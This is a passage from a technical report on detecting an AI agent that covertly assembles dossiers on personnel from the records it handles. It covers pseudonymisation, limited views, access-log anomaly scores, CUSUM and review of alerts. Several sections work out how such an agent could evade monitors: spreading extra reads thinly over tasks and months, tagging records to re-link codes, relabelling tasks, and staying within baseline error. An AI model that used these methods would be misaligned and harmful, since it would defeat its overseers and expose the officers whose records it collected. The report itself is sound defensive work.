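| Plus birth month and sex | 4,800 | 4.2 | About 310 | 19% |
| Plus birth year | 120,000 | 0.17 | About 16,900 | 86% |

At 19 percent, a file assembled from matching tasks would contain mostly facts about other people, but at 86 percent it would be mostly accurate and the codes would have had little effect.

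Real workforces are not spread evenly across ranks. A large base may have hundreds of sergeants but only one general, who would be identifiable from rank and base alone. The codes would therefore give the least protection to senior officials, whom the agent has more reason to collect information about because they are more likely to have authority over it.

Dates, places and unusual events can also link records. A travel claim for three days in Norfolk may match a medical appointment there on the same dates. Removing such details makes the text less useful. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested anonymised text against agents that could search the web. The version of its proposed method that best resisted identification kept only 72 to 76 percent of the text's useful content.

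*CAMP* (2026) describes software that tracks which personal details have appeared together in a conversation and replaces them with invented ones once the combination becomes too revealing. The model still gave coherent answers in all four test scenarios. A personnel gateway could apply the same check across tasks, but it could not remove details that the agent had already saved elsewhere.

An agent with permission to edit records could also mark an officer's travel file by adding an odd but harmless phrase to the comments, then look for that phrase in later tasks, when the officer has a different code. Using fixed forms without free-text fields would prevent this. Hiding the agent's earlier comments from it, unless the new task needs them, would also work.

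### What limited views cost

Some tasks need a real name, such as writing to the captain, checking a marriage certificate or working out whether two files belong to the same person. The gateway can handle many of these itself by inserting the name after the agent has drafted a letter, or by comparing two names and returning "match: yes". *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) examines tools that take the first approach, replacing personal data with placeholders and restoring it in the model's answer. When a task can't be handled this way, the office can reveal the name for that task only and log the disclosure.

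Hiding names affects some kinds of work far more than others. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing names usually lowered models' scores by less than 5 percentage points on several tests of reasoning and following instructions. On a test that required finding facts about particular people and things, most models' scores fell by 30 to 60 points. Most leave and pay decisions are probably more like the reasoning and instruction tests, since the rules do not depend on who the person is.

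Other decisions depend on the sensitive fact itself. *Say Something Else* (2026) compared ways of protecting personal details in 792 scenarios and found that replacing them with invented ones gave the best balance of privacy and usefulness. The advantage shrank in dealings with institutions, where the request often depends on the real detail. A decision on a hardship payment, for example, depends on the size of the debt, so a code can't replace the amount.

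New codes also stop an agent from detecting useful patterns. It could not detect that a traveller had submitted the same hotel bill in March and April, because the two claims would appear to come from different people. The office would have to use software with access to true identities to check for duplicates and fraud.

A view that omits rows without notice can mislead an agent, just as a budget that withholds records can. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends that an agent facing a partly forbidden request refuse it, return the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow it. Computed answers can also hide errors in the data. An agent that sees only "eligible: no" cannot tell that the recorded balance is wrong, so a captain who disputes the answer needs a person who can open the file.

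Someone also has to maintain the views. If an office has 40 kinds of task and each draws on three systems, it needs 120 definitions of permitted rows and fields. A change to the leave rules or a database can make several of them wrong at once. Staff under pressure may widen a view until the complaints stop, and nobody has a similar incentive to narrow it again.

The component that chooses the view can be wrong or deceived. All of Noyan's test tasks were legitimate, and Noyan warns that a classifier will grant too much if an attacker has altered the task description. An agent that writes assignments for its sub-agents could also misstate the task, by describing a leave check as a full review of the captain's suitability. Zhu and Wang's gateway avoids this by using only the user's original request. Fixed rules can also make some of the component's decisions. Noyan estimates that using a fixed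 list of permitted cases to decide on external email reduces the share of tasks that lose a needed permission from 21 to 18 percent.

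## Finding unusual patterns in access logs

When a task-limited view is too broad, the log records an agent's reads as authorised even if the task didn't require them. An anomaly detector may still find these reads because it flags unusual access, whether or not that access breaks a rule. It compares recent entries in the joined log with a description of ordinary access and raises an alert if they differ enough.

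### From log entries to an alert

The detector first turns log entries into features, which are numbers describing access to one person's records over a period. The total number of reads is one feature, but others better indicate that someone is assembling a file. The table shows three of these for the officer in the worked case, assuming that the agent makes its extra reads during tasks about other people and that the officer has no open case, such as a claim or an investigation.

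| Feature, over 30 days | Concentrated version | Thin version | Innocent reason for a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that supplied records about the officer | 6 | 6 | An overseas move |
| Tasks about other people that opened the officer's records | 1 | 12 | The officer signs many people's orders |
| Reads while the officer had no open case | 12 | 12 | A clerk opened the case late |

The detector then needs a baseline, the range of values each feature normally takes. An office can draw it from the officer's own history or from people in similar posts. The officer's own history accounts for records that are always read often. But if the agent was already collecting during the period used to set the baseline, its extra reads become part of that baseline.

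A simple score adds up how rare each value is:

score = −log₁₀ p(1) − log₁₀ p(2) − log₁₀ p(3),

where p(i) is the share of people whose value for feature i is at least as high. If the officer's values are ones that one person in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100 would reach in an ordinary month, the score is 2 + 3 + 2 = 7. That would be a one-in-10-million result if the features were unrelated, but an officer who is moving overseas may have high values for several at once. The score is therefore more useful for ranking people than as a probability. An office with time to investigate 20 people a month can set its threshold at the score that one person in 1,000 exceeds.

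Company systems work the same way at a larger scale. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database* describes one that computed more than 100 features from about 5.5 million computer actions a day by some 5,500 employees. It notes that each action in a harmful combination may be legitimate in another context, and that this context is often recorded elsewhere, in organisation charts, project assignments and working hours. The third feature in the table likewise requires a connection to the systems that list open cases.

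For agents, most of the data to analyze comes from tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) collects each tool's inputs, outputs and order of use at a gateway, without needing the agent's prompts or internal reasoning, and classifies each run as normal or abnormal. A detector like this could detect the concentrated version of the worked case but would have much more trouble with the thin version.

### Communities of hospital staff

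Hospitals had to deal with authorised users reading the wrong files long before AI agents raised the same problem. In *Detecting Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Information Systems* (2012), Chen, Nyemba and Malin describe software that uses the access log to infer communities of staff who treat the same patients, then measures how far each employee's reading departs from those communities. They tested it on six months of access logs from a large medical centre, with simulated snoopers added. A second version, which also used the patients' diagnoses, did best when there were few snoopers. A larger number could hide among similar accesses, and the simpler version was then safer.

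Scoring whole employees has a drawback, since a nurse who looks up one neighbour and otherwise works normally will seem normal overall. A companion method from the same group, at Vanderbilt University, scores single accesses instead. For each patient s, it takes everyone who opened the record in a given period and averages the similarity of every pair, based on how much their patients overlap. The score for employee u is

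score(u, s) = Sim(s without u) − Sim(s),

the rise in average similarity when the software leaves that employee out. Suppose four colleagues have a similarity of 0.6 with one another and an outsider has 0.1 with each of them. The average over all ten pairs is 0.4, and it rises to 0.6 without the outsider, who scores 0.2. Leaving out one of the colleagues lowers the average to 0.35, a score of −0.05.

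The group tested this on 30 weeks of Vanderbilt logs, covering about 1.3 million accesses by 6,015 employees to the records of 130,457 patients. They inserted random accesses and measured how often an inserted one ranked above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The result was about 65 percent when an employee made one improper access and about 90 percent when the same employee made 30. The method therefore lost most of its power when improper accesses were spread thinly, even in a setting that suited it. It also worked poorly for patients with large care teams, whose members had so little in common that adding an unrelated employee barely changed the average.

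Community detection suits agents less well than nurses. If 20 identical agents take tasks from one queue, each reads the records of a nearly random sample of employees and none belongs to a community, so the agent assembling the dossier would look like the other 19. The method is more promising for the clerks who direct the agents, or for specialist agents that normally deal with one unit or one kind of record.

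### Why agents need their own baselines

Most commercial detectors base their definition of normal activity on human behavior. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a typical rule that raises an alert when a person reads service data many times in 30 minutes. The agent service in the worked case averages about 42 reads every half-hour, day and night, so such a rule would either trigger constantly or have to be switched off. One version in that study learns during a 12-hour warm-up which rules misfire on which accounts, then suppresses them automatically.

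A 12-hour warm-up would be far too short for personnel work. The service completes 200 tasks in that time, which would concern only about 1 percent of the 20,000 people. The study's behaviour-based detector also tracks each account over time without comparing accounts, so it could miss an agent that splits its reads among several identities.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that finding gradual changes across sessions requires a baseline that persists between them, which current deployment frameworks do not provide. A defence organisation would have to build this baseline itself, on top of the joined log.

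*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) notes that agents are more predictable than people in some respects, although they can also evade detection in more sophisticated ways. An agent that settles the same kind of travel claim hundreds of times will probably open much the same records each time. A clerk's reads vary more because clerks get interrupted, forget things and go back to check. One unnecessary read may therefore stand out more in an agent's log than in a clerk's, provided the detector compares the task with others of the same kind.

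That regularity lasts only while the model stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can update a model without changing its name, so an organisation may not know that its agent has changed.

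Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. The researchers had no confirmed list of changes, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. Their check uses the probabilities a model assigns to a single fragment of text and costs about 14 cents a year in model usage. A personnel office could easily run this check alongside its detector if its provider reveals those probabilities.

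*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when an agent moves to a new model version, the organisation should suspend it, discard the old baseline and build a new one from a validation run before the agent resumes work. This prevents false alerts and false confidence, but it would stop 400 tasks a day in the worked case. Running the new model on completed tasks before the switch would give much the same information with less disruption.

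Counting by subject also makes the detector less sensitive to such changes. Suppose a new model reads six records per task instead of five. The service's monthly total rises from 60,000 to 72,000. That increase is about 49 times the standard deviation of 245 calculated earlier, so it triggers any alarm on the total. The average per person rises only from 3 to 3.6, and a count of 15 for one person is still very unusual.

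Changes in the workload are easier to predict. Transfers bring more travel, housing and medical checks, so a sensible baseline for a person depends on that person's tasks:

expected reads = Σ (number of tasks of kind k) × (usual reads for kind k).

An officer with a relocation and two pay corrections in June has a higher expected number of reads than one with no tasks. The formula fails if the agent can create or relabel tasks, because the agent could raise the officer's expected number to make extra reads look normal.

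### False alarms in the worked case

With an ordinary average of three reads per person and an alert threshold of 15, the officer's expected count, the false-alarm rate looks excellent. If reads arrive independently, the chance that an ordinary person reaches 15 in a month is

1 − Σ e^(−3) 3^k / k! ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, with the sum running from k = 0 to 14.

That is about 7 in 10 million. Across 20,000 people it gives about 0.013 false alarms a month, or one in six years.

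The threshold of 15 is still too high. The officer's ordinary reads vary, so in about 42 percent of months the total would fall below it even with the dossier included. Lowering the threshold to 12 would catch the dossier every time and produce only about 1.4 false alarms a month.

Mixing in other traffic makes the dossier much harder to detect, as it did with shared accounts. If ten such services share the organisation's work and the monitor can only count reads about each person across all ten combined, the dossier raises the officer's count from 30 to 42. About 2.2 percent of people, or roughly 440 a month, would reach 42 by chance.

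These figures assume that reads are independent. The table repeats the calculation for the grouped reads considered earlier, where each task makes five reads about one person.

| What the monitor counts for each person | Ordinary average | Threshold | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reads, one service | 3 | 15 | 0.013 |
| Independent reads, ten services | 30 | 42 | 440 |
| Reads in groups of five, one service | 3 | 15 | 462 |
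| Reads in groups of five, ten services | 30 | 42 | 3,055 |
| Tasks, one service | 0.6 | 12 | Almost none |
| Tasks, ten services | 6 | 18 | 1 |

Grouping services multiplies the false alarms found for a single service because any three tasks about the same person now reach the threshold. Counting distinct tasks, as suggested earlier, removes nearly all of these false alarms for the thin version, even when ten services share a total.

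But tasks come in clusters too. If 200 of the 20,000 people are going through a move or a long illness and average eight tasks a month, about 22 of them will reach 12 in a given month. Before choosing a threshold, the office has to look at how its own counts vary over several months, including busy ones, because a formula can't show how much its tasks cluster.

### How much can stay hidden

An agent can also respond by spreading its extra reads over more tasks. To see how much this helps, suppose a detector uses an audit like those described earlier to count reads that no other record explains. Let b be the usual number of such reads per task, and e the average number the agent adds per task.

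The evidence from a task is the average logarithm of a ratio: how probable the log would be with the extra reads, divided by how probable it would be without them. For independent counts this equals

(b + e) ln((b + e)/b) − e.

When e is small compared with b, ln(1 + e/b) is approximately e/b − e²/2b². Substituting this cancels the terms in e and leaves about e²/2b, so halving the excess in each task cuts the evidence from that task to about a quarter.

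Evidence from separate tasks adds up, so n tasks provide

n × e²/2b.

If the detector raises an alert when the evidence reaches a level L, the agent has to keep e below √(2bL/n). The total that can stay hidden is n times that amount, or

√(2bLn).

The number of extra reads an agent can hide grows with the square root of the number of tasks it works on. An agent with four times as many tasks can hide only about twice as many extra reads in total, or about half as many per task.

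If 6 percent of the service's 60,000 monthly reads are unexplained, then b, the number of unexplained reads per task, is 3,600/12,000, or 0.3. With L set at 6.9, which means the log is 1,000 times as probable with the extra reads as without them, the agent can hide about 223 reads in a month and about 772 in a year. If the hidden total grew in proportion to the number of tasks, the yearly total would be nearly 2,700.

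This limits bulk collection, but 223 reads are enough for 18 dossiers of 12 records. In the worked case, choosing the right way to group the reads makes far more difference than gathering more data. The 12 extra reads provide only 0.02 units of evidence when the detector adds up all tasks, but about 39 when it counts reads for the officer alone, who would ordinarily have 0.18 unexplained reads a month.

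The derivation assumes that tasks are independent, that the excess is small and steady, and that no single extra read is identifiable as such. Its weakest assumption is that the office knows the baseline b exactly. A 5 percent error in b amounts to 180 reads a month and 2,160 a year, well above the 772 that the square-root rule allows. An agent that stays within that error can make extra reads in proportion to its number of tasks. Checking the baseline often is therefore as important as keeping a long log.

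Spreading reads over time helps the agent more when the target is one person, because the dossier needs a fixed number of records however long the collection takes. Twelve extra reads in one month raise the officer's count from a normal three to 15. If reads are independent, that count is about 190,000 times as likely when the agent is adding 12 reads as when it is not. If the agent spreads the same 12 reads over three months, the count is 21 instead of a normal nine, and the ratio falls to about 330. Over a year, the count is 48 instead of 36, and the ratio is only 6. With 20,000 people to watch and perhaps one dossier among them, a ratio of 330 is weak evidence and a ratio of 6 is almost none.

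### Accumulating evidence over time

A monthly count resets to zero each month, while a sequential test keeps accumulating evidence and raises an alert whenever there is enough. The best-known sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for quality control in factories.

For each person the test keeps one number, S, and updates it monthly:

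S becomes max(0, S + x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)).

Here x is the number of unexplained reads that month, λ₀ is the ordinary average, and λ₁ is the average the office wants to detect. With λ₀ at 0.18 and λ₁ at 1.18, each unexplained read adds 1.88 points and each month subtracts one, so most people's scores stay at or near zero. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset an agent's later unexplained reads.

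An alert threshold of 9.9, the natural logarithm of 20,000, keeps false alarms to about one a month across the whole workforce. An agent that reads one extra record about the officer each month raises the score by about 1.2 points a month on average. The alert therefore comes after roughly eight months, when the agent has already read eight of the 12 records.

That result depends heavily on the quality of the audit. Under the poorer explanation rules considered earlier, a person averages 0.81 unexplained reads a month. A test adjusted to that background would need about 22 months to detect the agent, but the agent finishes the dossier in 12. A slower agent can also escape detection under the better rules. If it takes one extra record every three months, it completes the dossier in 36 months, while even a test designed for that pace needs about 48.

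CUSUM still improves on a calendar-month count because it has no monthly reset for the agent to wait for. It also suits the sealed counter described earlier, which would need to store only one number per person. The office has to update λ₀ when it changes the agent's model or workload, or ordinary reads will push up everyone's score.

### Two tests of detection across sessions

Two tests from 2026 measured how well monitors detect misuse that is visible only across several sessions. Both involve people who split a harmful job, such as a cyberattack, into parts that look harmless, so the results apply to dossiers only by analogy.

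*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps evidence from many user accounts. A language model first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Software then groups the request with earlier ones of similar meaning. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the worst of them together and decides whether to block the new one. Most requests never reach the last step, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no added delay.

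The researchers mixed 50 attacks into harmless traffic and compared the monitor with one that judged each conversation separately. They measured recall, the share of attacks in which a monitor blocked at least one harmful request, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless conversations in which it blocked something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate |
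|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |

Brown and colleagues report that the grouping monitor's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the rows for the two traffic levels use different false-alarm rates. In another comparison at the higher traffic level, the grouping monitor reached 85 percent recall with false alarms in 4.3 percent of harmless conversations, while the other monitor reached the same recall with false alarms in 9.01 percent.

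The worked case is harder than either setting because only 12 of its 12,000 tasks, about one in 1,000, contain an extra read. A false-alarm rate between 2.35 and 3.09 percent would also mean blocking or flagging 282 to 370 ordinary tasks a month.

A personnel monitor can group related activity more easily than the grouping monitor can, because each read of a personnel file carries an identifier for the person it describes. If those identifiers match across systems, wording has no effect on which reads belong together. In contrast, six testers who spent two months trying to defeat the grouping monitor found that a change of vocabulary could scatter related requests among several groups. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of nearby groups.

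Three monitors performed differently on CSTM-Bench, the test by Azarafrooz discussed earlier, when individual sessions looked harmless. Each set in the test contains 26 attacks and 14 harmless cases chosen to resemble attacks.

| What the monitor reads | Attacks found, easier set | Attacks found, harder set | False alarms on the 14 lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
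| Every request in order | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| The 50 most suspicious fragments | 25 | 19 | 3 |

The monitor that read everything missed six attacks in the harder set that the single-session monitor caught, apparently because a few suspicious sessions were hard to spot among many routine ones. Together the three monitors found 21 of the 26 attacks, but an office that ran all three would also have to deal with all their false alarms.

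There were too few cases for the exact ranking to mean much, but the pattern is consistent with the design by Brown and colleagues. In both tests, a language model did better when other software had first selected the relevant material. For dossiers, software can make that selection by counting accesses per subject.

### Checking the alerts

An alert is useful only if someone investigates it, and nobody had investigated the 1,103 unexplained readers in the Department of War's health audit. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a review of AI in cybersecurity, finds that both rule-based and learned detectors produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. Analysts need time to tell misuse from unusual but legitimate work because they have to consider the user's role, the task and the data involved.

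Suppose each alert about one person takes an hour to review, because the reviewer has to look at the task behind every read, and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work. Checking the 462 false alarms from counting clustered reads would take almost four reviewers. Checking the 3,055 from ten services together would take about 25, and they would have to recognise any alert about the dossier among thousands of innocent cases.

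Lowering the threshold exposes the dossier sooner but adds alerts to the review queue. The next table counts distinct tasks about one person in 30 days. It assumes the agent takes one extra record every two and a half days, the officer has no ordinary tasks that month, and each alert waits ten days for a reviewer.

| Tasks needed for an alert | False alarms a month | Extra records read by the alert | Extra records read by the review |
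|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 462 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 67 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

The ten-day wait does more harm than raising the threshold from three tasks to six. An office would probably do better with a threshold of five and same-day reviews than with a threshold of three and a permanent backlog. In the concentrated version, an agent can read all 12 extra records in one task within seconds. That is too fast for any reviewer, so only a check that runs before the read can stop it.

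The office can reduce the harm from delay by pausing the agent's access to the flagged person's sensitive records until the review, while the agent continues its other work. The pause affects few people if there are eight false alarms a month, but with 462 it would be as disruptive as a strict query budget.

A language model could also sort alerts before a person sees them. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes LogRAG, a system in which a language model reassesses only the log entries that another detector has already flagged. The paper warns that listing specific signs of trouble in the model's instructions may influence its judgement of borderline entries. For example, a model told to look for access to medical and disciplinary records might overrate the risk of a fitness review that properly needs both. The model should rank cases for the reviewer and give reasons, but it should not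 close any until the office has measured how many real cases it would dismiss.

Testing the detector and the reviewers requires known cases of dossier-building, and real ones are too rare. The office can add simulated cases to the log, as the Vanderbilt researchers did with improper accesses, and record how many the detector finds, how many the reviewers recognise and how long both take. The simulations should include slow collection over many months, and reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests.

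Reviewers will also repeatedly dismiss some kinds of alert, such as those about officers moving overseas, and the office will want to suppress those alerts. Each exception should name the person and the case, and expire when the case closes. A permanent exception for relocations would let an agent collect a file on anyone who is moving without triggering an alert.
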